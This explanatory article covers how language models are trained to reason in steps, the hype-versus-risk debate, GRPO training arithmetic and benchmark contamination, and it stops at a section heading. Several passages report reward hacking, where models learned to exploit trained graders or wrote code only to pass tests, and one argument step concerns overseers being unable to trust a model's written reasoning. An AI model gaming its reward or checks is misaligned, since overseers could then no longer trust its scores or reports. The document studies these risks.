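# Reasoning Gains in Large Language Models and the Dispute over Hype and Risk

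## The dispute and its basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2023 the models have become much better at problems that take many steps to solve, at first in school mathematics and short pieces of code, and more recently in research mathematics and software tasks that would take a skilled person hours. Some people who follow the field see this improvement as a lasting trend and a reason to treat the models as a near-term danger. Others think both the improvement and the danger are exaggerated.

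The disagreement is narrower than it often sounds. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, which draws on 2026 interviews with researchers on both sides, reports that nobody denies the models can produce significant and accurate results. The researchers disagree about the process behind those results and how far anyone should trust it when the answer is hard to check.

### Tokens, steps and reasoning models

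Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". Engineers often build the vocabulary of tokens by starting with single characters, merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into one unit, and repeating this until the vocabulary is as big as they want. Each token gets an identifying number and a list of numbers that the model uses in its calculations.

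The program is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable values. Developers train it by having it predict the next token in an enormous amount of text and adjusting the values to improve its predictions. After enough training, the network will take "She poured the milk into the" and give "glass" a high probability and "ceiling" a tiny one. To write, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A network with only this training is called a base model. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions.

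The network has a fixed number of layers, and each prediction passes through them once. It can therefore do only the same number of sequential calculations before producing a token, whether the question is easy or hard. That number is enough to name the capital of France but poorly suited to a problem in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

For example, a bakery bakes 14 trays of 12 rolls. It sells three quarters of the rolls in the morning and 15 more after lunch, and packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does it fill?

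A model that has to answer at once gets a single pass to go from the question to the digit 3. Within that pass it must multiply, take a quarter, subtract and divide, in that order, with nowhere to write down a partial result. If the whole sequence does not fit, the likeliest token may be a number that merely looks right for a question of this kind, perhaps 4 or 6. A model that writes out its steps has an easier job:

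- 14 × 12 = 168 rolls.
- A quarter of 168 is 42, so 42 rolls remain at noon.
- 42 − 15 = 27.
- 27 ÷ 9 = 3 bags.

Each line needs only one or two operations. Once the model has written "42", that number becomes part of the input for its next prediction, so the written text serves as working memory. Each extra token also brings another pass through the layers. A large model may well solve this problem in a single pass, but its layers are finite, and a long enough series of dependent steps will exceed what one pass can compute.

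A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its answer. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers partly discovered and partly devised chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They found that a model answered simple logic and mathematics problems better when they gave it examples of worked solutions or asked it to think step by step.

Long problems remain difficult even when a model writes out its steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it finishes a 20-step problem without error about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20), and a 100-step problem about 37% of the time. A model that can find and correct its mistakes will do better, which is one reason developers stopped relying on prompts. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, often with false starts and revisions.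 OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. A longer chain requires more computation for every question. The industry calls this test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

The terms "chain of thought" and "reasoning model" imply that the models reason, which is disputed. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who labelled a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then assumed that the code understood. He advised them to label it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anybody. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics", and Quanta Magazine applies the phrase to both terms. Reasoning in the ordinary sense means reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically. A reasoning model produces text that has this form, but the definition leaves open whether the text records what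 actually led to the answer.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, usually the share a model gets right. Like a school exam, a benchmark contains only a sample of the problems that researchers want to know whether a model can solve. A score can mislead if the training data included the benchmark's problems or close copies of them, which is called contamination. It can also mislead if an accident in how the problems were written lets a model find the answers by a shortcut. When the best models score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers can no longer use it to tell those models apart.

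### The hype cycle

In everyday speech, hype means inflated publicity. The hype cycle is a more specific idea, which the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995 and still sells to companies deciding when to adopt a new technology. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025) describes five phases. An "innovation trigger", such as a breakthrough or a product launch, gets people talking. At the "peak of inflated expectations", use of the product grows, but there is more hype than proof. In the "trough of disillusionment", excitement fades and early adopters report disappointing performance and low returns. On the "slope of enlightenment", some adopters see benefits and others begin to understand how to fit the technology to their organisations. At the "plateau of productivity", the technology goes mainstream.

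Even in Gartner's account, a technology may not recover from the trough. In the longer description of this stage, producers fail or drop out, and investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters.

The vertical axis of the curve measures expectations. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* explains that Gartner places a technology on it using stock-market activity, media citations and enquiries from its clients, which together indicate how much confidence people have in the technology at the time. None of these inputs measures what the technology can do. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) presents the curves as a scorecard for separating hype from reality, but these inputs alone cannot support that use.

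The hype cycle's timing is also loose, which makes its forecasts hard to prove wrong. Gartner now says the journey through the cycle usually takes three to five years and that some innovations "fall off along the way". Mark Raskino, who helped to develop the model at Gartner, told The Irish Times that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years.

There is little academic research on whether real technologies follow the curve, and its findings are mixed. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They proposed keeping the notion of hype, though not necessarily the model, and looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older accounts of how technologies mature. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) covers internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity,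 and concludes that the patterns "vary a lot".

Other evidence is more favorable to the hype cycle model. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, describe a study in which Alkemade and Suurs examined several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three fuel technologies covered. But Shi and Herniman also criticize users of the model for being vague about what its vertical axis represents. Some studies count patents, others media coverage or internet searches, and these measures may not rise and fall together.

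The technologies on the oldest hype cycle chart had varied outcomes. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) looks back at Gartner's 1995 edition, which included object-oriented programming, "emergent computing" and speech recognition. The first became so common that nobody remarks on it, the second vanished from public view, and the third looked nearly ready but took decades longer to mature. A survey that began with today's successful technologies and worked backwards would miss the ones that vanished and make recovery look like the rule. The hype cycle is therefore a fair description of some cases, but it does not supply a base rate that anyone could apply to language models.

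Shi and Herniman offer a reason why expectations might surge and collapse with little change in the technology. Early on, few people have hard information, so they rely on enthusiasm, which is easy to adopt, spreads quickly and fades as quickly. Expectations based on working products are fewer and take longer to form, but they last. Together, the two produce a total that rises, falls and then settles. This theory has had only a first attempt at a test. If it is right, a slump in enthusiasm is weak evidence of whether the technology itself has stopped improving.

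Hype about language models can fade while the models keep improving. On 23 August 2024, for example, Kovanovic (2024) placed generative AI on Gartner's curve in *The AI hype is ending* and suggested that it might now become useful. OpenAI released o1 less than three weeks later. Kovanovic may have been right about the mood, and he did not predict that the models would stop improving.

### What "hype" and "serious risk" mean

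People who call the progress of language models hype may be making any of three claims, and they do not always say which. They may mean that benchmark scores do not measure real ability, because the models have seen the problems before or have found shortcuts. They may mean that the ability is real but will stop growing for lack of data, money, electricity or ideas. Or they may mean that the ability changes little outside the laboratory, because paid work is messier than a benchmark.

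The dispute involves three questions that need different evidence. Testing models on new problems that they cannot have seen in training helps show whether their scores reflect ability. Assessing growth requires measurements over time and some account of what has been driving the gains. Assessing the effect outside the laboratory requires looking at companies and their output, since even a perfect exam score does not establish that effect. A person can consistently believe that the models solve hard mathematics by legitimate means and that they will change little in most offices.

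According to Gartner (2026), concern about generative AI has moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves. Only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, while more than 60% expect to do so within two years. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. The cancellation figure deserves some caution because it is a forecast from a firm that sells advice on these decisions.

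In this dispute, a serious risk is a real chance, within the next few years, of severe harm such as many deaths or the loss of services that a large population depends on. A person could cause the harm by misusing a model, or a system could cause it by acting against the instructions of the people responsible for it. Lost jobs and mediocre software are real problems, but they fall outside this definition, as do dangers that only machines several decades away could pose. A serious risk need not be likely, because even a chance of a few per cent would be reason enough to act if the harm were large.

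Under these definitions, a product can be both hyped and a serious risk, because it can deliver less than its buyers expect and still be capable of great damage. In the 1920s, for example, American companies falsely advertised radium water, which was poisonous, as a tonic for many ailments.

Unreliability also matters less to an attacker than to a customer, so a system that disappoints nearly all its paying users can still be good enough to do harm. No bank would use a system that succeeds at a task in one attempt out of 20. But an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, and loses nothing by failing, has a better than 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100). Real attempts are seldom fully independent, and failures can alert a defender, so the true figure would be lower.

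Overselling can add to the danger. Gartner observes that organisations are deploying increasingly capable systems before they have the controls to manage them safely. Inflated expectations are plausibly part of the reason, since a company afraid of being left behind has less patience for precautions.

The three claims about hype therefore weaken the case for danger to different degrees. If the scores are an illusion, that case is much weaker. If the models stop improving, their existing abilities remain available. If ordinary firms get little out of the models, that offers little reassurance about people who need to succeed only once to cause harm.

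The argument from "the models reason better" to "the models are a serious risk" therefore has multiple steps, and it can fail at several of them. Not every step has to hold in full. For instance, if the models' present ability were already enough to cause some severe harm, further growth would not be necessary. The full argument runs as follows.

1. Training gives the models a skill at many-step problems that carries over to problems unlike the ones they practised on.
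2. Their results in tests and in mathematics reflect that skill, not leaked answers or shortcuts.
3. The failures that remain are not of a kind that would prevent serious harm.
4. Overseers cannot count on the written steps to reveal what a model is doing in time to stop it.
5. The skill holds up over tasks that take a person hours or days.
6. It survives outside the laboratory, where instructions are vague and nobody has prepared the problem.
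7. Growth continues for long enough to reach whatever level a severe harm requires.
8. Reasoning over many steps is what stood between the models and some particular danger, such as a major cyberattack, so that an improvement in it makes that danger greater.

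## How language models are made to reason in steps

### Prompting

Developers first got language models to write out their steps by changing the prompt, with no further training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Google put a few solved examples in front of every question. At the time, such examples usually gave only a question and its answer, but the team also included the working. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the solution shows that two cans hold six balls and that five plus six is eleven. The team wrote eight such examples and reused them on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks.

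Writing out the working raised the score of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, from 17.9% correct to 56.9%. It raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. The method helped most on problems that took several steps. On a set of one-step problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without it.

Small models gained little or nothing from the method and wrote steps that read fluently but made no sense. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network), although a PaLM model with 62 billion had already tripled its score, from 9.6% to 29.9%. That model still made mistakes that the 540-billion-parameter version avoided. Asked how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from 4 feet of wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger model converted the wire to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

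Two tests fit the account that written steps serve as a model's working memory. To check whether the extra tokens helped only by adding computation, the researchers had PaLM and LaMDA, another Google model, print a row of dots as long as the equation they needed and then answer. The models did about as well as with no working at all. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either, so the steps did more than help the models retrieve relevant facts. These tests don't show whether newer models can reason without written text.

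A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then used a second prompt to extract the answer. This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompting with eight worked examples still gave a higher score on GSM8K, 48.7%. On a common-sense benchmark, the added sentence lowered the score slightly.

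The five-word prompt "Let's think step by step" cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the skill must already have been in the network. Kojima and colleagues concluded that large models had untapped abilities that a simple prompt could bring out. There is now a similar suspicion that the much more expensive training described below brings out existing abilities rather than adding new ones.

### Voting and grading

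A model that writes out its steps can still make a mistake at any of them. A simple remedy is to ask the same question several times. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model pick tokens with some randomness so that each question produced 40 different chains of thought, then took the most common final answer. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training.

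Voting works when the correct chains outnumber those that agree on any one wrong answer. Suppose 16 of 40 chains answer 8 to the wire problem and the rest are spread over ten different wrong numbers. The correct answer, 8, wins even though most chains are wrong. But if 20 chains fail to convert feet to inches, 24 will win the vote, and sampling a thousand more chains will only repeat the mistake. A program must also be able to tell whether two answers match. Wang and colleagues restricted voting to problems whose answers come from a fixed set, which excludes essays and most proofs.

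Another remedy is to train a second model as a grader and have it choose among solutions. In outcome supervision, the simplest method, the grader learns from many solutions, each marked right or wrong by its final answer alone. A solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning therefore still counts as a good example. In process supervision, the grader learns from marks on the individual steps.

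Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two at OpenAI. They paid people to label steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, as positive, negative or neutral. The labels counted only up to the first mistake. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get the most from the labeling, they mainly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current grader rated highly, since the grader must have misjudged at least one step in each.

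The trained grader estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these chances to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 95% each give 0.60. If one of the ten drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.06, so one doubtful step is enough to give a low score to a solution that otherwise looks sound. The grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among many solutions per problem. It beat both the outcome grader and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On more than 200 questions from recent school and competition exams, written too late to be in the training data, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome grader and 61.3% for voting.

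Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that their main comparison was not quite fair, because the two graders had been trained on different data. They repeated it on a smaller scale with identical data, using their large grader in place of human labellers, and process supervision again did better. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues had found process and outcome supervision about equal on grade-school problems, so the advantage may depend on how hard the problems are.

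Human labels are slow and expensive, so later researchers have looked for substitutes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one in which a grader model writes out its reasoning about a solution and then predicts whether the outcome is right. Its reward depends only on that prediction. Graders that check the steps accurately tend to predict better and receive more reward, so training improves step-checking without anyone labelling a step.

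### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, unlike voting and grading, which select from what a model already writes. The version behind today's reasoning models is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training adjusts the network so that successful attempts become more likely. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one, and for code, it runs a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

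OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. *OpenAI o1 results*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known set of abstract puzzles, describes o1 as applying the "let's think step by step" method in training as well as in use. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, but it published scores for o1 and for GPT-4o, its main model without this training. The figures below are for a single attempt per question.

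| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition for strong high-school mathematicians) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge across 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

The gain is very large in mathematics and small in general knowledge, partly because GPT-4o had little room left to improve on MMLU. But people comparing answers to open-ended questions also preferred o1-preview, the early version of o1, for mathematics, coding and data analysis, though not for some ordinary language tasks.

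The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), which later appeared in Nature. The paper's cleanest experiment produced a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took its base model, gave it no examples of good reasoning, and asked only that it write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to keeping this format, and did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

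R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over multiple attempts. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it checked its work and changed its approach more often, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. At step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both the score and the length of the attempts jumped.

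DeepSeek also found that the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when it went back over its work, and called this an "aha moment". The label is arguably a wishful mnemonic, in McDermott's sense. DeepSeek measured a change in the text and a much higher score, and the score is the better evidence that something useful had happened.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate more training examples, kept the good ones, added writing and other general material, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. During training, it also rewarded the model for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly worse at solving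 problems.

### How the training adjusts the model

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it raised a small model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

1. The model writes a group of different attempts at the same problem.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, r.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each attempt: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
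4. It adjusts the network so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative one become less probable.

If two attempts in a group of eight are correct, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

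Training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when fewer attempts in its group succeed. If one attempt out of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. If seven are correct, each success gets only +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every attempt's score equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group about getting the answer right. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

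GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group average, whereas an older algorithm, PPO, compares it with the expected reward predicted by an additional neural network. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves the memory this network would occupy but usually needs many more attempts per problem, because it scores each attempt only relative to the others in its group. DeepSeek used groups of 16. Not everyone divides by the standard deviation, but *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) found that doing so improved training in its experiments.

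The algorithm also has to avoid lurching too far on the evidence of a few attempts. It compares the probability of each attempt under the adjusted model with its probability under the model that wrote it. Call this ratio ρ. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

The clip function holds ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, a correct attempt with an advantage of 1.73 contributes more as its probability rises, until the rise reaches 20%. The contribution then stays at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so raising the probability further gains nothing. For a wrong attempt, there is no further gain once the probability has fallen by 20%. DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit, in the first round of training for R1. It found that a low limit cut off the learning signal for many tokens and a high one could make training unstable.

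The last term penalizes the new model for drifting from a reference copy. D is zero when the two assign an attempt the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. β sets the weight of the penalty. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over the whole of training while staying close to a recent version.

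This procedure doesn't identify which steps were good. In the right-or-wrong version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, the advantage depends only on the attempt's final reward and is the same for every token. A chain that recovers from a mistake therefore gets credit for the mistake too, and a chain that fails because of one bad step in ten loses credit for all ten. The method works because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, and this difference adds up over many attempts.

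### Test-time compute and its price

OpenAI published two charts with o1, showing that the model's AIME score rose smoothly with more training and also when the finished model spent more computation on each question. The second result was new, and it meant that a developer could get better answers from the same network by letting it write for longer.

Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the computation by the same factor. A straight line therefore means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* pointed out that the two axes probably cover very different sums of money, because a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training once but pays for test-time compute on every question. OpenAI's announcement gives neither token counts nor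 prices.

*Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a later article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares Google's Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched on and off, using an index of benchmarks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. Reasoning raised the model's score from 55 to 71, but it also raised token use from 7.4 million to 160 million, about 22 times as many, and made the user wait longer. Efficiency varies a good deal between models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 reached the same score, but Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens and GPT-5.1 used 81 million.

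A developer can also use test-time compute for more attempts instead of longer ones. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^64).

Someone must still recognise the correct answer. On average about three of the 64 attempts will be right, and a majority vote will pick a wrong answer if one appears more often. A high pass@64 is therefore useful mainly to someone with a reliable way to check answers. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on AIME with one attempt, 83% with a majority vote over 64, and 93% when a trained grader ranked 1,000 attempts.

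OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, show this even more clearly. A version of o1 with extra training in programming wrote many candidate programs and could submit 50 per problem. Choosing the 50 at random would have earned 156 points on average. Choosing them with test cases and a trained grader earned 213, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model earned 362 points, above the threshold for a gold medal, without any selection procedure, because the contest's judging software identified which programs worked.

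A model's accuracy on a single attempt is easy to confuse with its accuracy by majority vote over many attempts. The DeepLearning.AI article puts o1-preview 43 percentage points ahead of GPT-4o on AIME, 56.7% against 13.4%, but those scores use each model's most common answer over 64 attempts. With one attempt each, the gap is 35 points.

### Does the training create ability or bring it out?

DeepSeek described R1-Zero as having developed new reasoning strategies through trial and error. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute how new these strategies are in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argue that if training had created new ability, the trained model should solve problems that its base model cannot solve in any number of attempts. They tested this with pass@k at large values of k.

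With one attempt per problem, the trained models did much better than the base models. But the base models improved faster with more attempts, and on every mathematical benchmark tested they overtook the trained models somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. On AIME 2024, two other trained models led their base models by nearly 30% at one attempt but lost that lead as attempts increased. In one training run, further training improved the model's results on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts.

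Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. In a hypothetical case, a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 80% and lowers B to zero, so the average score on one attempt rises from 6% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, since its chance of solving B at least once is 1 − 0.98^256, or over 99%, while the trained model solves only A.

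GRPO makes this outcome plausible. The model learns only from its own attempts. If it would solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a success less than 2% of the time, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. Making the rewarded chains more likely also makes other chains less likely, because probabilities must sum to one, and some of those other chains may be the only ones that solve a different problem.

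Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 tries. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of reasoning behind the rarest successes. Among the hardest solvable problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 out of 25 on GSM8K and five out of six on AIME, with one further AIME case too ambiguous to count. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain the whole effect. The pattern also appeared in coding, which is a stronger test because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

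They also used perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, to measure how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. The trained model's chains were already among those the base model was likely to write. Some of the base model's long chains also contained the reflective passages that DeepSeek had attributed to training.

Two replies appeared within months. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argued that earlier training runs had been too short. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, taking steps to stop it from settling too early on a few kinds of solution. They reported that it then solved some problems that its starting model had failed at every attempt. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, criticized the measure. They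 counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and found that the trained models then stayed ahead at large k. But they used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on how accurate its judgments were.

Both sides may be right about the models they tested. Yue and colleagues' main mathematical experiments used openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. They referred throughout to "current" methods, and suggested that longer training, better exploration and interaction over several turns might get past the limit. In 2026 Ildiz and colleagues tried a modest form of such interaction, telling the model whether its attempt had failed and letting it try again. With their version of GRPO, most of the improvement came from second attempts that corrected a failed first one. This suggests that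 training can improve a model's use of feedback. It doesn't settle where the skill came from, because they compared training methods and did not test what the base model could do with enough tries.

The dispute also matters less than its wording implies. Pass@k at k = 1,000 measures what a model might do for someone who can run 1,000 attempts and reliably identify a correct one. If a task has five parts, each dependent on the one before, and a model gets each part right 5% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 3.2 million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each part to 60%, the model completes the task about 8% of the time. One could still say that training only brought out an ability the base model already had, but for anyone relying on the model or worried about it, only the trained version can do the task.

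The origin of the skill matters more for forecasting. If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a base model can already do, progress will depend on better base models, and training on top of them will bring one large gain followed by smaller ones. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from chains of thought written by a stronger model, can add solutions the base model lacked. DeepSeek released several small models made this way. Distillation can spread an ability, but because it requires a stronger model, it does not explain how the strongest models acquired theirs.

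### Why the method favours checkable tasks

R1-Zero's training used 32 problems per step, 16 attempts per problem and 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts. A person who took five minutes to mark each attempt would need more than 200 years of full-time work, while a program can compare an answer with the correct one in a fraction of a second. This difference in speed is the main reason the largest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where answer keys and automatic tests already existed in large numbers.

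DeepSeek considered using a trained grader for reasoning tasks but decided against it, because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders during long training. Any trained grader makes some mistakes, and a model that earns reward from it millions of times will eventually find them. Graders that judge individual steps have the same problem. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against one can pick up habits that raise its score without improving its reasoning. Process supervision is therefore riskier as a source of reward than as a way to choose among finished solutions, where it worked well in 2023.

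DeepSeek used trained graders for helpfulness and harmlessness, since no program can check either. It trained the helpfulness grader on 66,000 pairs of answers, using its own earlier model to judge which was better, and the harmlessness grader on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. In the last round of training, it used these graders for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking. R1-Zero, which had no such stage, performed poorly at writing and open questions.

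Automatic checks also miss some flaws. A program that compares final answers will reward a lucky guess, and one that runs tests will reward code written only to pass those tests. But how persuasive a solution sounds does not affect whether its answer matches the key.

Some researchers are trying to extend automatic checking to the steps themselves. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes building solutions from small operations, each of which declares the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it gives. A program can then check every step against the declaration, without human labels or a trained grader that could be fooled. This catches steps that don't fit together, but not steps that fit and are still poor choices. When a task consists of actions rather than calculations, it is often unclear whether a step was sensible until the whole task has succeeded or failed.

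## What the gains amount to in tests and in mathematics

The gains are large on benchmarks with answer keys and in mathematics, where training with automatic checks should help most. It is harder to show that they come from skill rather than contamination or shortcuts.

### Five benchmarks

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Rein and colleagues, who published it in 2023, chose questions that specialists answered correctly and that skilled people from other fields usually got wrong, even with web access. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

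Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in January 2025 and kept only questions that leading models had failed, so the first scores were bound to be low. A new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would have scored higher than the models used for filtering.

FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 uses puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by acting.

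| Benchmark | Best score at or near launch | Later high score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 94% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (January 2025) | 48% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, without tools, February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
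| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Google announced the three scores from February 2026, and newer models may have passed them.

### Leaks, faults and the harness

GPQA's questions have been public since 2023, so a model may have been trained on them, and a score of 94% is weak evidence by itself. ARC Prize reduces this risk by testing models on unpublished problems. It calls the set "semi-private" because a company's servers still receive the problems whenever ARC Prize tests that company's model.

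A benchmark can suffer from leaked problems and faulty tests at once. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests decide whether each fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Leaks raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so no one can infer from a score of 80% how many of the bugs a model could fix without having seen them in training.

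Epoch AI also found errors in its own benchmark, FrontierMath. In June 2026 it published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems, down from 50, so the two FrontierMath scores in the table come from different sets. The corrections can't explain much of the rise, though. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answer keys, so that no model could score on them, a score of 5% would amount to only about 9% of the sound problems (5 / 0.58). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 97.6% on the corrected set (42 of 43 problems). It then solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

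Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage the text a model works from during a long game.

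The lower figure is the right one for comparing GPT-6 Astra with its rivals or with the 0.5% of six months earlier. The higher figure better shows what a determined user could get out of the model, since users can also improve the harness, the software around it. Reporting a rise from 0.5% to 99.9% would attribute the whole improvement to the model, when part of it came from the harness.

### From answers to proofs

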